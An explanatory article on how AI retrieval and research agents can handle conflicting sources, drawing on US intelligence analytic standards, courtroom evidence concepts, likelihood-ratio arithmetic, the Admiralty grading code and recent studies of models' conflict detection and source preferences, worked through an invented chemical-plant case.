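# Structured procedures for AI systems that must reconcile conflicting sources of evidence

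## The problem of conflicting evidence, and a case to work through

Structured procedures for conflicting evidence are written sequences of steps for reaching a conclusion when sources disagree. In a typical one, the user judges each source, checks whether reports that agree have separate origins, compares rival explanations, decides whether the support is strong enough to act on, and states how certain the conclusion is. Intelligence agencies and courts developed these steps for human analysts, judges and jurors. AI systems have since run into the same problem, because many of them answer questions from documents they fetch from the web. Those documents contradict and copy one another, and some exist only to mislead.

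### How disagreement reaches an AI system's answer

The simplest design of this kind is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system searches a collection for the passages that best match the question and gives them to a language model, which answers from them and from what it learned in training. No step compares the passages with each other. Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026) observe in *EvidentialRAG* that most such systems still treat retrieved passages as mutually consistent, although sources can disagree because facts change over time, someone makes an error, the wording is ambiguous, or the matter is uncertain.

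A source conflict exists when two or more retrieved documents make claims about the same matter that cannot all be true. *ConflictRAG* (2026) gives the example of a question about vitamin D, which may retrieve a 2010 guideline of 400 international units and a 2020 guideline of 600 to 800. A conventional system joins the two texts end to end and may produce an inconsistent answer without telling the reader that the guidelines differ. The model may also have learned another figure in training that conflicts with both documents. Such conflicts can greatly reduce accuracy. In *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Thinking gave the appropriate kind of answer in 78.4% of cases without conflict, but in only 36.2% of cases where the documents contained conflicting opinions. That is one model from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

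A research agent is an AI system that plans its own searches, reads many pages over several rounds and writes a report with citations. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) discusses products including OpenAI Deep Research, Google Deep Research, Perplexity and Elicit, and finds that such agents are converging on the same cycle of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces the agent's tools to three: one searches the web and returns a title, an address and a short extract for each hit, one fetches the full text of a page, and one stops the search. The model then writes its report from the pages it has collected. The same paper finds that the main difficulty is reconciling sources and organising the result, rather than looking up scattered facts.

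Disagreement can enter, or drop out of sight, at each step:

- **Search.** The agent chooses which pages to open from titles and extracts, so one side of a dispute may go unread.
- **Reading.** In the design of *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), several reader agents extract snippets, an aggregator combines them into a "mini-report" for each task, and a writer combines the mini-reports. If two contradictory pages fall under different tasks, no single mini-report contains the contradiction.
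- **Notes.** The agent in *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) has an instruction to summarise its earlier turns and keep the information it considers important. Later turns work from that summary. A dissenting page that the agent leaves out has no way back into the report unless the agent happens to find it again.
- **Writing.** In a long text, as *ArbGraph* (2026) warns, an error in a key claim can spread and disrupt the whole.

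The common five-step cycle has no step for weighing sources against one another. The usual measures of quality do not fully make up for this. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis* scores a report on whether the collected pages support it, whether it is consistent across them, and whether it completes the task. A report that repeats a false page could do well on all three.

### What intelligence analysts require of themselves

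Tradecraft means the working methods and standards that intelligence analysts learn to follow. In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, sets the standards for analysis in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). The current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), replaced one from June 2007, and ODNI has amended it since.

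The directive followed two failures. The 9/11 Commission found that the agencies had produced many reports on Osama bin Laden's organisation but no comprehensive review of what they knew, what they did not know and what that meant. In the last weeks before the attacks, nobody working on the late leads connected them to the large number of warnings. In October 2002, the agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and had biological and chemical weapons. After the invasion, investigators found no rebuilt programme and no substantial stockpiles. In July 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee put much of the blame on analytic tradecraft, according to PBS NewsHour's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004).

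Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act that December. The Senate Governmental Affairs Committee named the 9/11 Commission's report as the immediate origin of its bill. One section of the Act, now in the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, provides for regular reviews of finished intelligence. Reviewers are to check whether a product describes the quality of its sources, expresses uncertainty properly, separates intelligence from the analyst's assumptions and judgements, and includes alternative analyses where appropriate. The first four of ICD 203's nine tradecraft standards cover the same four points. An amendment of December 2025 to the U.S. Code requires stand-alone training in ICD 203, and ODNI relies on it to address analytic bias in its separate directive on AI.

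Five of the nine standards deal directly with conflicting evidence, and the Iraq case shows the purpose of each. The presidential WMD Commission (2005), which reported a few months after the Act, said the agencies were "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraqi weapons.

Standard 1 requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, including access, motive, possible bias, the age of the information and the chance of deception. Nearly all the information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Serious doubts about him arose inside the agencies before Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations, but the WMD Commission's *Case Study* found that they never reached Powell.

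Standard 2 requires analysts to explain their uncertainty. They must say how likely something is, using the directive's fixed scale of words, and how confident they are and why. The 2002 estimate did not convey how thin its evidence was.

Standard 3 separates information from assumptions and judgements. In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024) applies this to an AI tool that summarises a surveillance report. The tool would first have to state that a driver went through stop lights and drove the wrong way down a one-way street. It could then add that such driving may indicate an attempt to shake off surveillance, but only with a source for that inference. A summary saying only that the driver moved "evasively" would omit the facts behind the judgement.

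Under Standard 4, analysts should consider alternative hypotheses systematically. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and most agencies concluded that they were for enriching uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts in effect set that evidence aside by concentrating on whether the tubes could work in centrifuges.

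Standard 6, on clear argument, includes a duty to acknowledge significant contrary information. When Iraq stated that the tubes were for rockets, analysts described the statement as a cover story. Evidence for their theory and evidence against it both ended up counting as support. (The four remaining standards concern relevance to the reader, changes from earlier judgements, accuracy, and the use of graphics.)

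It is less clear how well anyone can check compliance. In *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019), 15 raters scored 64 analytical reports on a rubric drawn from the directive. The reliability of a single rater was 0.37 on a scale where 1 means full agreement, which counts as poor. Averaging three raters raised it to 0.61, and averaging all fifteen raised it to 0.90. The raters were humanities postgraduates with two hours of training, so professional reviewers may do better. Still, wording such as "properly describes" evidently leaves much to the reader's judgment, and a language model given the same wording would have the same latitude. The experiment did not show whether reports that meet the standards are more often right.

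### The vocabulary of courts

Courts divide the problem into separate decisions. Admissibility is whether the court may consider an item of evidence. Weight is how much an admitted item counts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* discusses it under three properties: probative value (roughly, how far the item supports a claim), sufficiency and completeness. A law-course handout, *Relevance, Probative Value, and Preponderance of the Evidence*, illustrates the difference between admissibility and weight with an eyewitness whose testimony the court admits but the jury gives no weight because it believes the witness is lying. Jurors weigh items of evidence, singly and together, rather than counting them. The standard of proof is the threshold of support a claim must reach before a court, or an AI system, acts on it. The burden of proof determines which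 side loses when the evidence does not settle the matter. These terms follow Anglo-American usage, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no single approach to evidence is common to all legal systems.

These legal terms also apply outside the courtroom. The WMD Commission wrote that analysts had "shifted the burden of proof" because they came to require evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons. Retrieval resembles a ruling on admissibility because a high search ranking gets a page in front of the model but doesn't determine how far the model should believe it.

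### Where the comparison is weak

Analysts and courts have time, identifiable sources and the power to question witnesses, which most AI systems lack. A court can compel a witness to return for cross-examination. An intelligence agency can usually find out who its informant is, what access they had and how reliable their earlier reports were. A research agent typically has minutes or hours and a set of web pages, some of them anonymous. It can run another search, but it cannot ask a page's author how they learned what they wrote.

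This contrast is easy to overstate. The Curveball case shows that an agency can have the means to vet a source and fail to use them. Analysts also work under time pressure. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, an analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital platforms reward speed and can make deeper understanding harder to sustain.

The supply of evidence also differs. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief points out that the American standards date from a world of scarce and secret information, where the usual product was a long written report. A web agent more often has too many pages, many of which may repeat each other. So the steps that deal with copying probably matter more for AI systems than the original procedures suggest, and the steps that depend on questioning a source need a substitute.

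### Odds and likelihood ratios

A little arithmetic makes the weighing of evidence easier to inspect. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A claim with a 20% chance of being true has an 80% chance of being false, so its odds are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Odds of *a* to *b* convert back to a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*).

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. The rule for updating, a form of Bayes' theorem, is one multiplication:

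new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 people have an infection, so the prior odds for any one of them are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. A medical test comes back positive for 60% of infected people and 10% of healthy people. A positive result is six times as likely if the person is infected, so its likelihood ratio is 6. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives new odds of 1/9 × 6 = 6/9, or 2 to 3, which is a probability of 40%. Counting people gives the same answer, since 60 infected and 90 healthy people test positive, and 60 out of 150 is 40%. Even after fairly strong evidence, the infection is less likely than not because it was uncommon to begin with.

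A ratio below 1 counts against the hypothesis, and a ratio of 1 leaves its probability unchanged. For example, a negative result occurs in 40% of infected people and 90% of healthy ones, so its ratio is 4/9, and it lowers the probability of infection from 10% to a little under 5%.

One can multiply the ratios for several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent, meaning that an error in one does not make the same error in another more likely. Suppose a second test, with the same accuracy and unrelated causes of error, also comes back positive. The odds go from 2/3 to 2/3 × 6 = 4, a probability of 80%. If the second result is just a photocopy of the first, its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 40%.

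### The Norvale case

In this invented case, a user asks a research agent whether the Norvale chemical plant stopped production on 3 March. The agent's searches return six documents.

| Document | What it is | What it contains | Likelihood ratio for a stoppage |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Statement by the plant's operator | A denial that production stopped | 2/3 |
| D2 | Article in a regional newspaper | Quotations from two unnamed workers who say it stopped | 4 |
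| D3 | News site | A rewording of D2 | None yet |
| D4 | News site | A rewording of D2 | None yet |
| D5 | Electricity grid data | A 70% fall in the site's power draw | 8 |
| D6 | Page styled as an engineering institute's report, on a new website | A claim that the plant merely switched to its own generators | None yet |

Before the agent reads any of this, the prior odds of a stoppage are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The prior odds and the three ratios are assumptions for illustration. In a real inquiry, someone would have to estimate such numbers, and reasonable people would disagree about them, but they could see where they disagreed.

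The ratio of 2/3 for D1 means that the operator's denial is somewhat less probable if the plant stopped than if it kept running. The ratio is only a little below 1 because an operator may have reasons to deny a real stoppage. The newspaper article is four times as probable if the plant stopped as if it kept running, and the fall in power draw is eight times as probable.

D1 flatly contradicts D2, and D3 and D4 repeat D2's side. D5 contradicts none of the others, since it records electricity drawn from the grid, not chemicals produced. D6 accepts the fall in power but offers another cause for it that would make both the operator's denial and the grid data true. D3, D4 and D6 have no ratio yet because the agent still has to find out whether the two news sites did any reporting of their own and who is behind the institute's page.

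## Finding the disagreement and telling the reader about it

The first step is to establish what the sources disagree about. It produces a conflict record, which lists each disputed claim, the documents on either side and the likely reason they differ. The later steps use this record. Even edited collections contain disagreements. *Conflict Blindness* (Kurfalı, 2026) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict other information there.

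### From documents to claims

Two documents can agree on twenty points and contradict each other on one, so the system splits each document into claims that can each be true or false independently. It then groups claims about the same thing, place and time, and looks for contradictions only within each group.

A system that skips the grouping can report conflicts that don't exist. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, a search for when Toyota "first came" returned extracts with the years 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the years referred to different events in the company's history, such as the release of its first cars. A system that read only the extracts would have recorded the three years as conflicting answers.

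Under Hossain and colleagues' rules for this alignment, "New York City" and "NYC" count as one answer, and two numbers or dates conflict only if they differ by more than a tolerance set for the task. When the system can't tell whether two wordings mean the same thing, it treats them as different answers and accepts more uncertainty. This avoids hiding a real conflict but causes some false alarms.

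Ordinary search technology cannot detect disagreement unaided. Search systems commonly compare texts through embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. "The plant stopped" and "the plant did not stop" are about the same thing, so their embeddings are close. In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated a paraphrase, a contradiction and an unrelated sentence for each of 5,000 facts. In a small, widely used embedding model, the three kinds overlapped, and a larger model separated them only partly. One extra layer, trained for the purpose, did separate contradictions from paraphrases, so the embeddings contain the information, but a system needs a dedicated component to extract it.

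Grouping also keeps the work manageable. Six documents make 15 pairs and twenty make 190, and a single dispute can show up in many of those pairs. Each entry in the record should include the claim's exact wording, its source, its publication date and the date it refers to. The two dates often differ, and the next task depends on them.

### Why the sources differ

The right response to a conflict depends on its cause. *DRAGged into Conflicts* distinguishes four causes, shown here with examples from its test questions.

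| Cause | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| The sources mean different things | The "biggest" airport is King Fahd in Saudi Arabia by area, but another by passengers | Give both answers and what each one measures |
| A source is out of date | Pages count 35, 37 or 38 countries that recognise same-sex marriage | Give the newest figure |
| The sources hold different opinions, or studies disagree | Whether fasting benefits people with diabetes | Describe each view neutrally |
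| A source is wrong | One page gives the date of a television season's last episode as its release date | Give the correct date and leave the wrong one out |

Handling every disagreement the same way causes errors. Preferring the newest page works for a count of countries, but on a contested question it favours whoever wrote last. A neutral summary suits the diabetes question, but for the television season it would present a mistake as a point of view. The airport example isn't strictly a source conflict, because both answers can be true.

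The benchmark has 458 search questions with about nine results each. Two annotators labelled every question and a third reviewed the labels. They found 115 questions where the sources meant different things, 115 with conflicting opinions or research, 62 with outdated pages and only 5 with a false source. The researchers chose questions likely to provoke disagreement, so these counts are a poor guide to ordinary searches.

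When the researchers told the models the true cause of a disagreement, the share of appropriate answers rose by an average of 24 percentage points. When the models had to work out the cause first, it rose by 9. Much of the difficulty evidently lies in identifying the cause.

Newer models are somewhat better at choosing the right category. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, ran 406 of the same questions in October 2026. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose correctly for 61.3% of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash for 70.0%. Allowing Gemini 3.8 Flash more thinking, as its default setting does, did not help, and it scored 66.7%. Eleven cheaper models that only choose among fixed options scored between 50.0% and 67.0%.

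Splitting the task into simple yes/no questions made all eleven cheaper models worse. One of these models tended to answer that opposing opinions could all be correct, and it classified 89 of 102 opinion conflicts as compatible answers. Publication dates had no measurable effect on these models' choices, although dates ought to be the main clue that a page is out of date. Every system did badly on false sources, but the test included only four such cases, so that result means little. Because error rates are this high, the cause given in a conflict record should be provisional, so that later steps can change it.

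### How analysts and courts expose contradictions

ICD 203 requires analysts to mention contrary information and to bring significant differences in judgement, such as those between two agencies, to the reader's attention. A useful record of such differences names who holds each view. The classified version of the 2002 estimate on Iraq recorded that the intelligence offices of the State and Energy Departments disagreed with the majority about the aluminium tubes. The public version mentioned only that "some" specialists disagreed, so its readers could not know that the dissenters included the Energy Department, which employed leading government experts on centrifuges.

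Courts look for contradictions within a single source as well as between sources. In cross-examination, the opposing lawyer may confront a witness with a prior inconsistent statement, an earlier account that differs from their current testimony. Under the US federal rules of evidence, the witness normally gets a chance to explain or deny the statement before the lawyer introduces other evidence of it, since the contradiction may be a misunderstanding. Usually the earlier statement only reduces the witness's credibility. It counts as evidence of the facts it describes only under certain conditions, for example if the witness made it under oath at an earlier hearing.

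An AI system can borrow both ideas. It can search for earlier statements by the same source, and it should not assume that the first version was true just because the story changed. The closest it can come to giving the witness a chance to explain is to read both statements in full context and look for a meaning that reconciles them.

### What models do without being asked

In *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, Kurfalı and Östling (2025) tested whether models mention a contradiction that nobody has warned them about. They hid three incompatible statements in about 5,000 words of Wikipedia text. One question asked for the capital of Xaltruvia, an invented country, and the text gave it as Fyrundell, Zequarith and Dralveth in different places. No answer was correct, so a good reply would point out the contradiction. They varied the statements' order, spacing and number of repetitions, as well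 as the topic of the surrounding text, for a total of 1,764 combinations.

On average across ten models, 82.6% of replies gave a single name, 14.2% gave more than one, and 3.1% declined or expressed doubt. The share giving a single name ranged from 64.6% for Qwen2.5-32B to 98.2% for Gemma-2-9B. Repeating a name made models more likely to choose it. In a trial of 50 texts, two stronger models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, consistently detected the contradiction and usually refused to choose. The researchers left them out of the full experiment, partly to save money, so the averages describe mostly small models.

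Kurfalı calls this failure conflict blindness. A conflict-blind answer has support in some of the documents but leaves out the rest, whereas a hallucinated answer has support in none. The answer "Fyrundell" would pass a citation check because a passage in the text names it as the capital.

A larger model did no better in a later version of the test. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) placed two conflicting names in collections of news articles. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave a single name in all 2,400 queries on texts of about 1,000 words. The set-up encouraged this, since the prompt asked for only the full name and the researchers kept reasoning to a minimum. Without the instruction to give only the name, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 1,113 of 3,000 queries (37%). The wording of a request therefore matters a great deal, but the model still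 left most of the contradictions unmentioned when asked an open question about a short text. The experiment did not test how newer models behave with more reasoning.

The language of the articles determined which of the two names the models chose in fewer than a tenth of cases. In those cases, the models usually chose the name in a Chinese, English, German or Turkish article over the name in a Russian one. The same models could find names in Russian text when there was no competing name.

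### Asking for a balanced report

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to be balanced. To test it, one needs a measure of how well a report acknowledges disagreement, and Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, propose one. A language model splits the report into claims and checks each claim against every source document, labelling the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. The first score is the share of claims with at least one document on each side. The second score averages the following ratio over all claims:

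contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

Lower is better for both. In the Norvale case, documents D2, D3 and D4 support the claim "the plant stopped production on 3 March", while D1 contradicts it directly and D6 by implication, so the claim's ratio is 2/5. The claim "workers say production stopped, but the operator denies it" has a ratio of 0, because the method counts a document as supporting a claim if it supports any part of it, so no document contradicts this one.

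The labelling works well. On 2,293 test claims, Gemini 3.5 Flash found 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of those it reported were real. The model was given a specific claim and told to check it. The contrast with the needle experiments suggests that models can recognise contradictions much more reliably than they report them unprompted.

Asking models for balance barely helped. The researchers had three models each write 100 short reports from conflicting passages, under three sets of instructions. When the instructions didn't mention conflict, 51.3% of the claims in GPT-5.4 Mini's reports were supported by some documents and contradicted by others. Advice to hedge and acknowledge conflicts lowered this to 50.4%, and detailed rules lowered it to 50.2%. Qwen3-32B did slightly worse with the detailed rules (55.8%) than with no advice (53.9%).

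The scoring method may partly explain this result. If a sentence attributes one view to source A and the opposite view to source B, the method may split it into two one-sided claims and count both as conflicted. So some of these reports may read as more balanced than their scores suggest.

Showing models specific conflicts worked better than general advice. Liu and colleagues had four models answer questions about common misconceptions from ten search results, then showed them the conflicts found in the evidence and asked again. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 points and was 0.8 to 2.2 points higher than with a prompt that only told the models to attend to the evidence. The feedback also did some harm. One model had correctly answered that Singapore bans the import and sale of chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several documents said chewing was illegal too.

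### Systems that look for conflicts before they write

*ConflictRAG* detects conflicts in a separate stage, before the model starts its answer. A small classifier uses embeddings to estimate whether each pair of documents conflicts, and a language model judges the pairs for which the classifier's confidence is below 0.7. This combination judged 90.8% of pairs correctly and cost 62% less than using a language model to check every pair, which was 95.1% accurate.

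The system caught 85.6% of the conflicts that GPT-4o had inserted into the test set, and 92.1% of its alarms were correct. The system's F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 88.7%. On naturally ambiguous questions, F1 fell to 83.4%.

The next stage sorts each conflict by type. For facts that change over time, the system prefers the latest source and notes the change. For opinions, it presents every view with its source. For other factual conflicts, it ranks the documents on qualities such as authority and recency and answers from the highest-ranked one. The sorting was correct 74.3% of the time. The scheme has no category for sources that mean different things, so the system could treat a question like the one about the biggest airport as a factual conflict and omit a valid answer.

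On three test sets, the full system's accuracy was 5.3 to 6.1 points higher than that of the best alternative, a prompt that asked the same model to find and resolve conflicts in a single step. GPT-4o graded the answers and seemed to favour the system's annotated format. A cautious correction for this reduced the gain to between 3.1 and 3.7 points.

The researchers also removed one part at a time. Without detection, correctness on the constructed test set fell from 71.4% to 54.8%, and without sorting it fell to 63.5%. A developer who measured only correctness would have little reason to keep the notes that tell the reader about a conflict, since removing them lowered it by only 1.3 points. But without those notes, a rating of the answers' transparency dropped from 4.35 to 1.42 out of 5.

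The system by Hossain and colleagues keeps a numerical measure of unresolved conflict. Suppose one source assigns a weight of 0.9 to "stopped" and leaves 0.1 uncommitted, while another assigns 0.9 to "kept running" and also leaves 0.1 uncommitted. Multiplying the weights gives 0.81 for the direct contradiction, 0.09 for each answer and 0.01 uncommitted. A classical rule discards the 0.81 and rescales the remainder, which leaves about 0.47 for each answer and 0.05 uncommitted. The new rule, in its strictest setting, adds the 0.81 to the uncommitted share, raising it to 0.82. The system then answers directly, explains the disagreement or declines to answer, depending on how uncertain the result is.

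On ambiguous questions from the CRAG benchmark, this system resolved 51.2% of conflicts, compared with 35.2% for an earlier design that checks the quality of retrieval. It still left almost half of the conflicts unresolved.

### Reporting too much conflict

A system that looks for disagreement will sometimes find it where there is none. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 73.3% of questions on contested opinions appropriately when it had to name the type of conflict first, roughly double its share without that step. On questions without any conflict, the same step lowered the share by 3.7 points. Models often hedged or offered several answers when the sources agreed. On contentious topics, the labelling method of Liu and colleagues also reported a conflict in about 16% of the 79 examples that had none. Readers who often see needless warnings may start to ignore the useful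 ones.

False balance is the related error of giving a fringe claim the same standing as a well-supported one. ConflictScore cannot detect this error because it treats all documents alike. A report could improve its score by hedging a sound claim that only one conspiracy website contradicts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest weighting documents by trustworthiness.

*DRAGged into Conflicts* calls for a system to disregard false sources, which is in some tension with ICD 203's rule that analysts should pass on significant contrary information. One way to satisfy both is to set a lower threshold for recording a contradiction than for reporting it. The system records every contradiction, because at this stage it has not yet judged the sources and may be wrong about which claim is fringe. It reports a contradiction if the contrary claim has some credible support and would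 change the answer if true. A false claim that the reader is likely to meet elsewhere may also be worth mentioning, as long as the report explains why it is false.

### The Norvale conflict record

The six Norvale documents form 15 pairs, six of which are contradictory, because D1 and D6 each conflict with D2, D3 and D4. All six contradictions concern the same claim, so they make one entry in the record. A second entry covers the fall in power. The record is based on the assumption that all the documents refer to the same site on 3 March.

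| Matter | One side | Other side | Provisional cause | Still to find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did production stop? | Yes: two unnamed workers in D2, reworded in D3 and D4 | No: the operator in D1, and D6 by implication | One side is wrong, or they mean different things by "stopped" | Whether D3 and D4 did their own reporting, and whether the workers meant the whole plant |
| Why did the power draw fall by 70% (D5)? | A stoppage: the agent's own inference | A switch to the plant's own generators: D6 | Two explanations of a fact that no document disputes | Who is behind D6, and whether anything else supports its claim |

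In the second entry, the agent inferred that a stoppage caused the fall in power. None of the six documents makes that connection, so the entry isn't a source conflict, and the record labels the connection as an inference. Without the label, a later step could treat it as something the grid data show directly.

The agent can already draft an honest passage for the user: "The operator denies that production stopped. A regional newspaper quotes two unnamed workers who say it did. The site drew 70% less power from the grid, which could mean a stoppage. A page on a new website attributes the fall to the plant's own generators, but the page's origin is unconfirmed." The draft gives no verdict, and D6 stays in it only until the agent has checked who published the page.

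## Judging each source and each report

The conflict record shows which documents disagree, but not which to believe. Intelligence analysts judge the source and the report separately. Source reliability is how far a source can be trusted in general, judged from its record, access and motives. Information credibility is how believable a particular report is, judged from its content and its fit with other evidence. Courts also rule on whether evidence is admissible.

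### The Admiralty code

British naval intelligence developed a system for recording both judgements during the Second World War. NATO and several national services still use it, usually under the name Admiralty code. A letter grades the source and a number grades the report. Icard (2024), in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*, gives the levels, summarised here:

| Source reliability | Meaning | Information credibility | Meaning |
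|---|---|---|---|
| A: Completely reliable | No doubts, and a record of complete reliability | 1: Confirmed | Independent sources confirm it, and it fits other information |
| B: Usually reliable | Minor doubts, but mostly valid information in the past | 2: Probably true | Unconfirmed, but fits other information |
| C: Fairly reliable | Some doubts, but some valid information in the past | 3: Possibly true | Unconfirmed, but agrees with some other information |
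| D: Not usually reliable | Serious doubts, but some valid information in the past | 4: Doubtfully true | Unconfirmed but possible, with no other information on the subject |
| E: Unreliable | A history of invalid information | 5: Improbable | Unconfirmed, and other information contradicts it |
| F: Cannot be judged | No basis for a judgement | 6: Cannot be judged | No basis for a judgement |

A grade of B2 means a probably true report from a usually reliable source. NATO doctrine tells officers to judge the source and the report independently, because an honest source can pass on a mistake and a habitual liar can tell the truth. Separate grades also help the analyst decide what to do next. If a report is graded B5, the analyst might check whether a good source misheard something. If it is graded E2, the analyst should look for a better source to confirm it.

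A grade of E means that the source has a history of false information, while F means that the analyst knows of no history. Software that converted the letters to numbers from 1 to 6 would wrongly rank a first-time witness below a source known for false information.

Suppose half of all unknown sources are well informed and the other half are guessing. The well-informed sources report a stoppage 90% of the time when one has happened and 10% of the time when none has. The guessing sources report one half the time either way. An unknown source then has a 70% chance of reporting a stoppage if there was one and a 30% chance if there wasn't, so its report has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, or about 2.3. The same report from a source that the analyst knows is guessing has a ratio of 1 and should not change the analyst's estimate. The ratio for unknown sources depends on how many of them are well informed.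 Anyone can start a website in minutes, so unknown web pages may include many fabrications, and their average ratio could be much lower.

The numbers are harder to apply than the letters. Level 5 covers reports that other information contradicts, which is true of both reports in any conflict. A report on a subject that no other source mentions could be a 4 or a 6. Level 1 requires confirmation from independent sources, so an officer who mistakes copies of a report for confirmation may give a rumour the top grade.

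### Whether people keep the two grades apart

People mostly don't grade the source and the report independently. In 1968, Baker, McKendry and Mace analysed 695 pairs of grades that US Army intelligence personnel had assigned during field exercises. Icard reports that in 608 of them (87%), the letter for the source and the number for the report had the same rank, as in A1, B2 or C3. The personnel never used 21 of the 36 possible combinations.

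Most of this result comes from a single grade, B2, which made up 518 of the 695 ratings. Among the other 177, the ranks matched in 90 (51%), far more than the 14% expected if officers had used the other 35 combinations equally often. Some matching is reasonable, because reliable sources tend to deliver true reports. The heavy use of B2 is harder to defend. Officers may have chosen it because it is good enough to justify passing a report on, but not so good that they would look gullible if the report proved false.

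The officers' credibility grades differed from the instructor's solution 49% of the time and their reliability grades 15% of the time. The wording of the levels probably contributes to the disagreement. In work by Johnson that Icard also cites, officers took "probable" to mean anything from 10% to 99%, averaging 51%.

Individual users are also inconsistent. Samet gave US Army captains two tasks in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (1975). In the first, they chose which of two camps was more likely to come under attack, given reports with grades such as A3 and C1. In the second, they assigned a probability to each grade separately. In about a third of cases, the probabilities for the two grades were equal or ranked them in the opposite order from the earlier choice.

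Samet's captains relied more on credibility than on reliability. Icard proposes a formal logic that follows the same principle, using credibility to set the initial rating and reliability to adjust it. However, the balance seems to depend on what people are asked to judge. When 74 Canadian and British analysts judged how accurate reports would be, they rated E1 above A5 but showed no clear preference between A3 and C1, or between C5 and E3. When they judged how trustworthy the information was, they favoured the more reliable source in all three pairs.

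People find it difficult to grade a source and its report separately, but an AI system can do this with two model calls, one that grades the source without seeing the report and one that grades the report with the publisher's name removed. In the second call, the model should rate how likely the report is to be accurate rather than how trustworthy it is, since the word "trustworthy" leads it to consider the source again. Three levels on each scale might be enough, because officers tend to group the six levels into three anyway.

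### Describing a source in words

A letter does not tell the reader why the source received it. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, also known as ICD 206, therefore requires a source descriptor, a short note on whatever affects a source's quality or credibility. The main points are the same as in ICD 203's first standard:

- Access, which is whether the source was in a position to know.
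- Motive and possible bias, including what the source gains if readers believe the report.
- Age, which covers both the date of the information and whether it is still current.
- Possible denial and deception, meaning that someone may have hidden information or supplied false information on purpose.

The directive also mentions accuracy and completeness, expertise, validation, and the technical details of collection. Analysts take the descriptor from the source document when the material is classified, but may write their own when it is public. A web agent nearly always works with public material, so its descriptors are only as good as its own research into the source.

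Two other provisions suit web research. Analysts should cite the most original source that has the information in a usable form, so they should not cite a rewritten article when the original is available. If a source can change, as web pages do, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. A research agent that saves only a page's address may be unable to show later what it read.

ODNI also strongly encourages a source summary statement, which assesses all the sources together. It covers their strengths and weaknesses, which matter most to the main judgements, and which corroborate or conflict with each other. In an AI system's report, one sentence could cover much of this: "This conclusion rests mainly on two unnamed workers and a set of electricity readings."

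### How language models rank sources

Models favour some sources over others even when nobody asks them to grade the sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured this in 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each question concerned an invented person, building or other entity, and two tables gave different values for one fact, such as a date of birth. The researchers measured the probability of each answer before and after attributing the tables to invented sources. They showed every pair of tables in both orders. Because the entities and sources were fictional, the models could not rely on knowledge of them from training.

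All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one without. Overall, they ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, followed by individual people and social media users. Eleven of the models put both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. This ranking is a reasonable starting point, but it leaves out access and motive. For example, an agency may want to hide an accident that only its employees witnessed.

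Repetition overturned the ranking. When a social media user's table appeared twice and the government's conflicting table appeared once, all 13 models favoured the social media user, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. Showing identical tables from two users produced a similar shift of 34 points, but naming both users above a single table produced a shift of only 6. The models evidently responded much more to the repeated text than to the number of users it was attributed to.

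An instruction to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers got better results by further training a model to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and adding a prompt about credibility. This reduced repetition bias by up to 79.2% and preserved at least 72.5% of the original source preferences, even for kinds of source absent from the training. They tested this method on only one small model, Gemma-3-4B. Deleting the duplicate would also have worked in their simple set-up, but copies on the web are often reworded and harder to recognise.

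Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor way to predict its behaviour. Schuster and colleagues compared stated and actual preferences in 195 cases and found them significantly opposed in 38. A system may therefore grade sources sensibly in one step and ignore those grades in the next. A developer can test for this by swapping the source labels on two documents and seeing whether the final answer changes.

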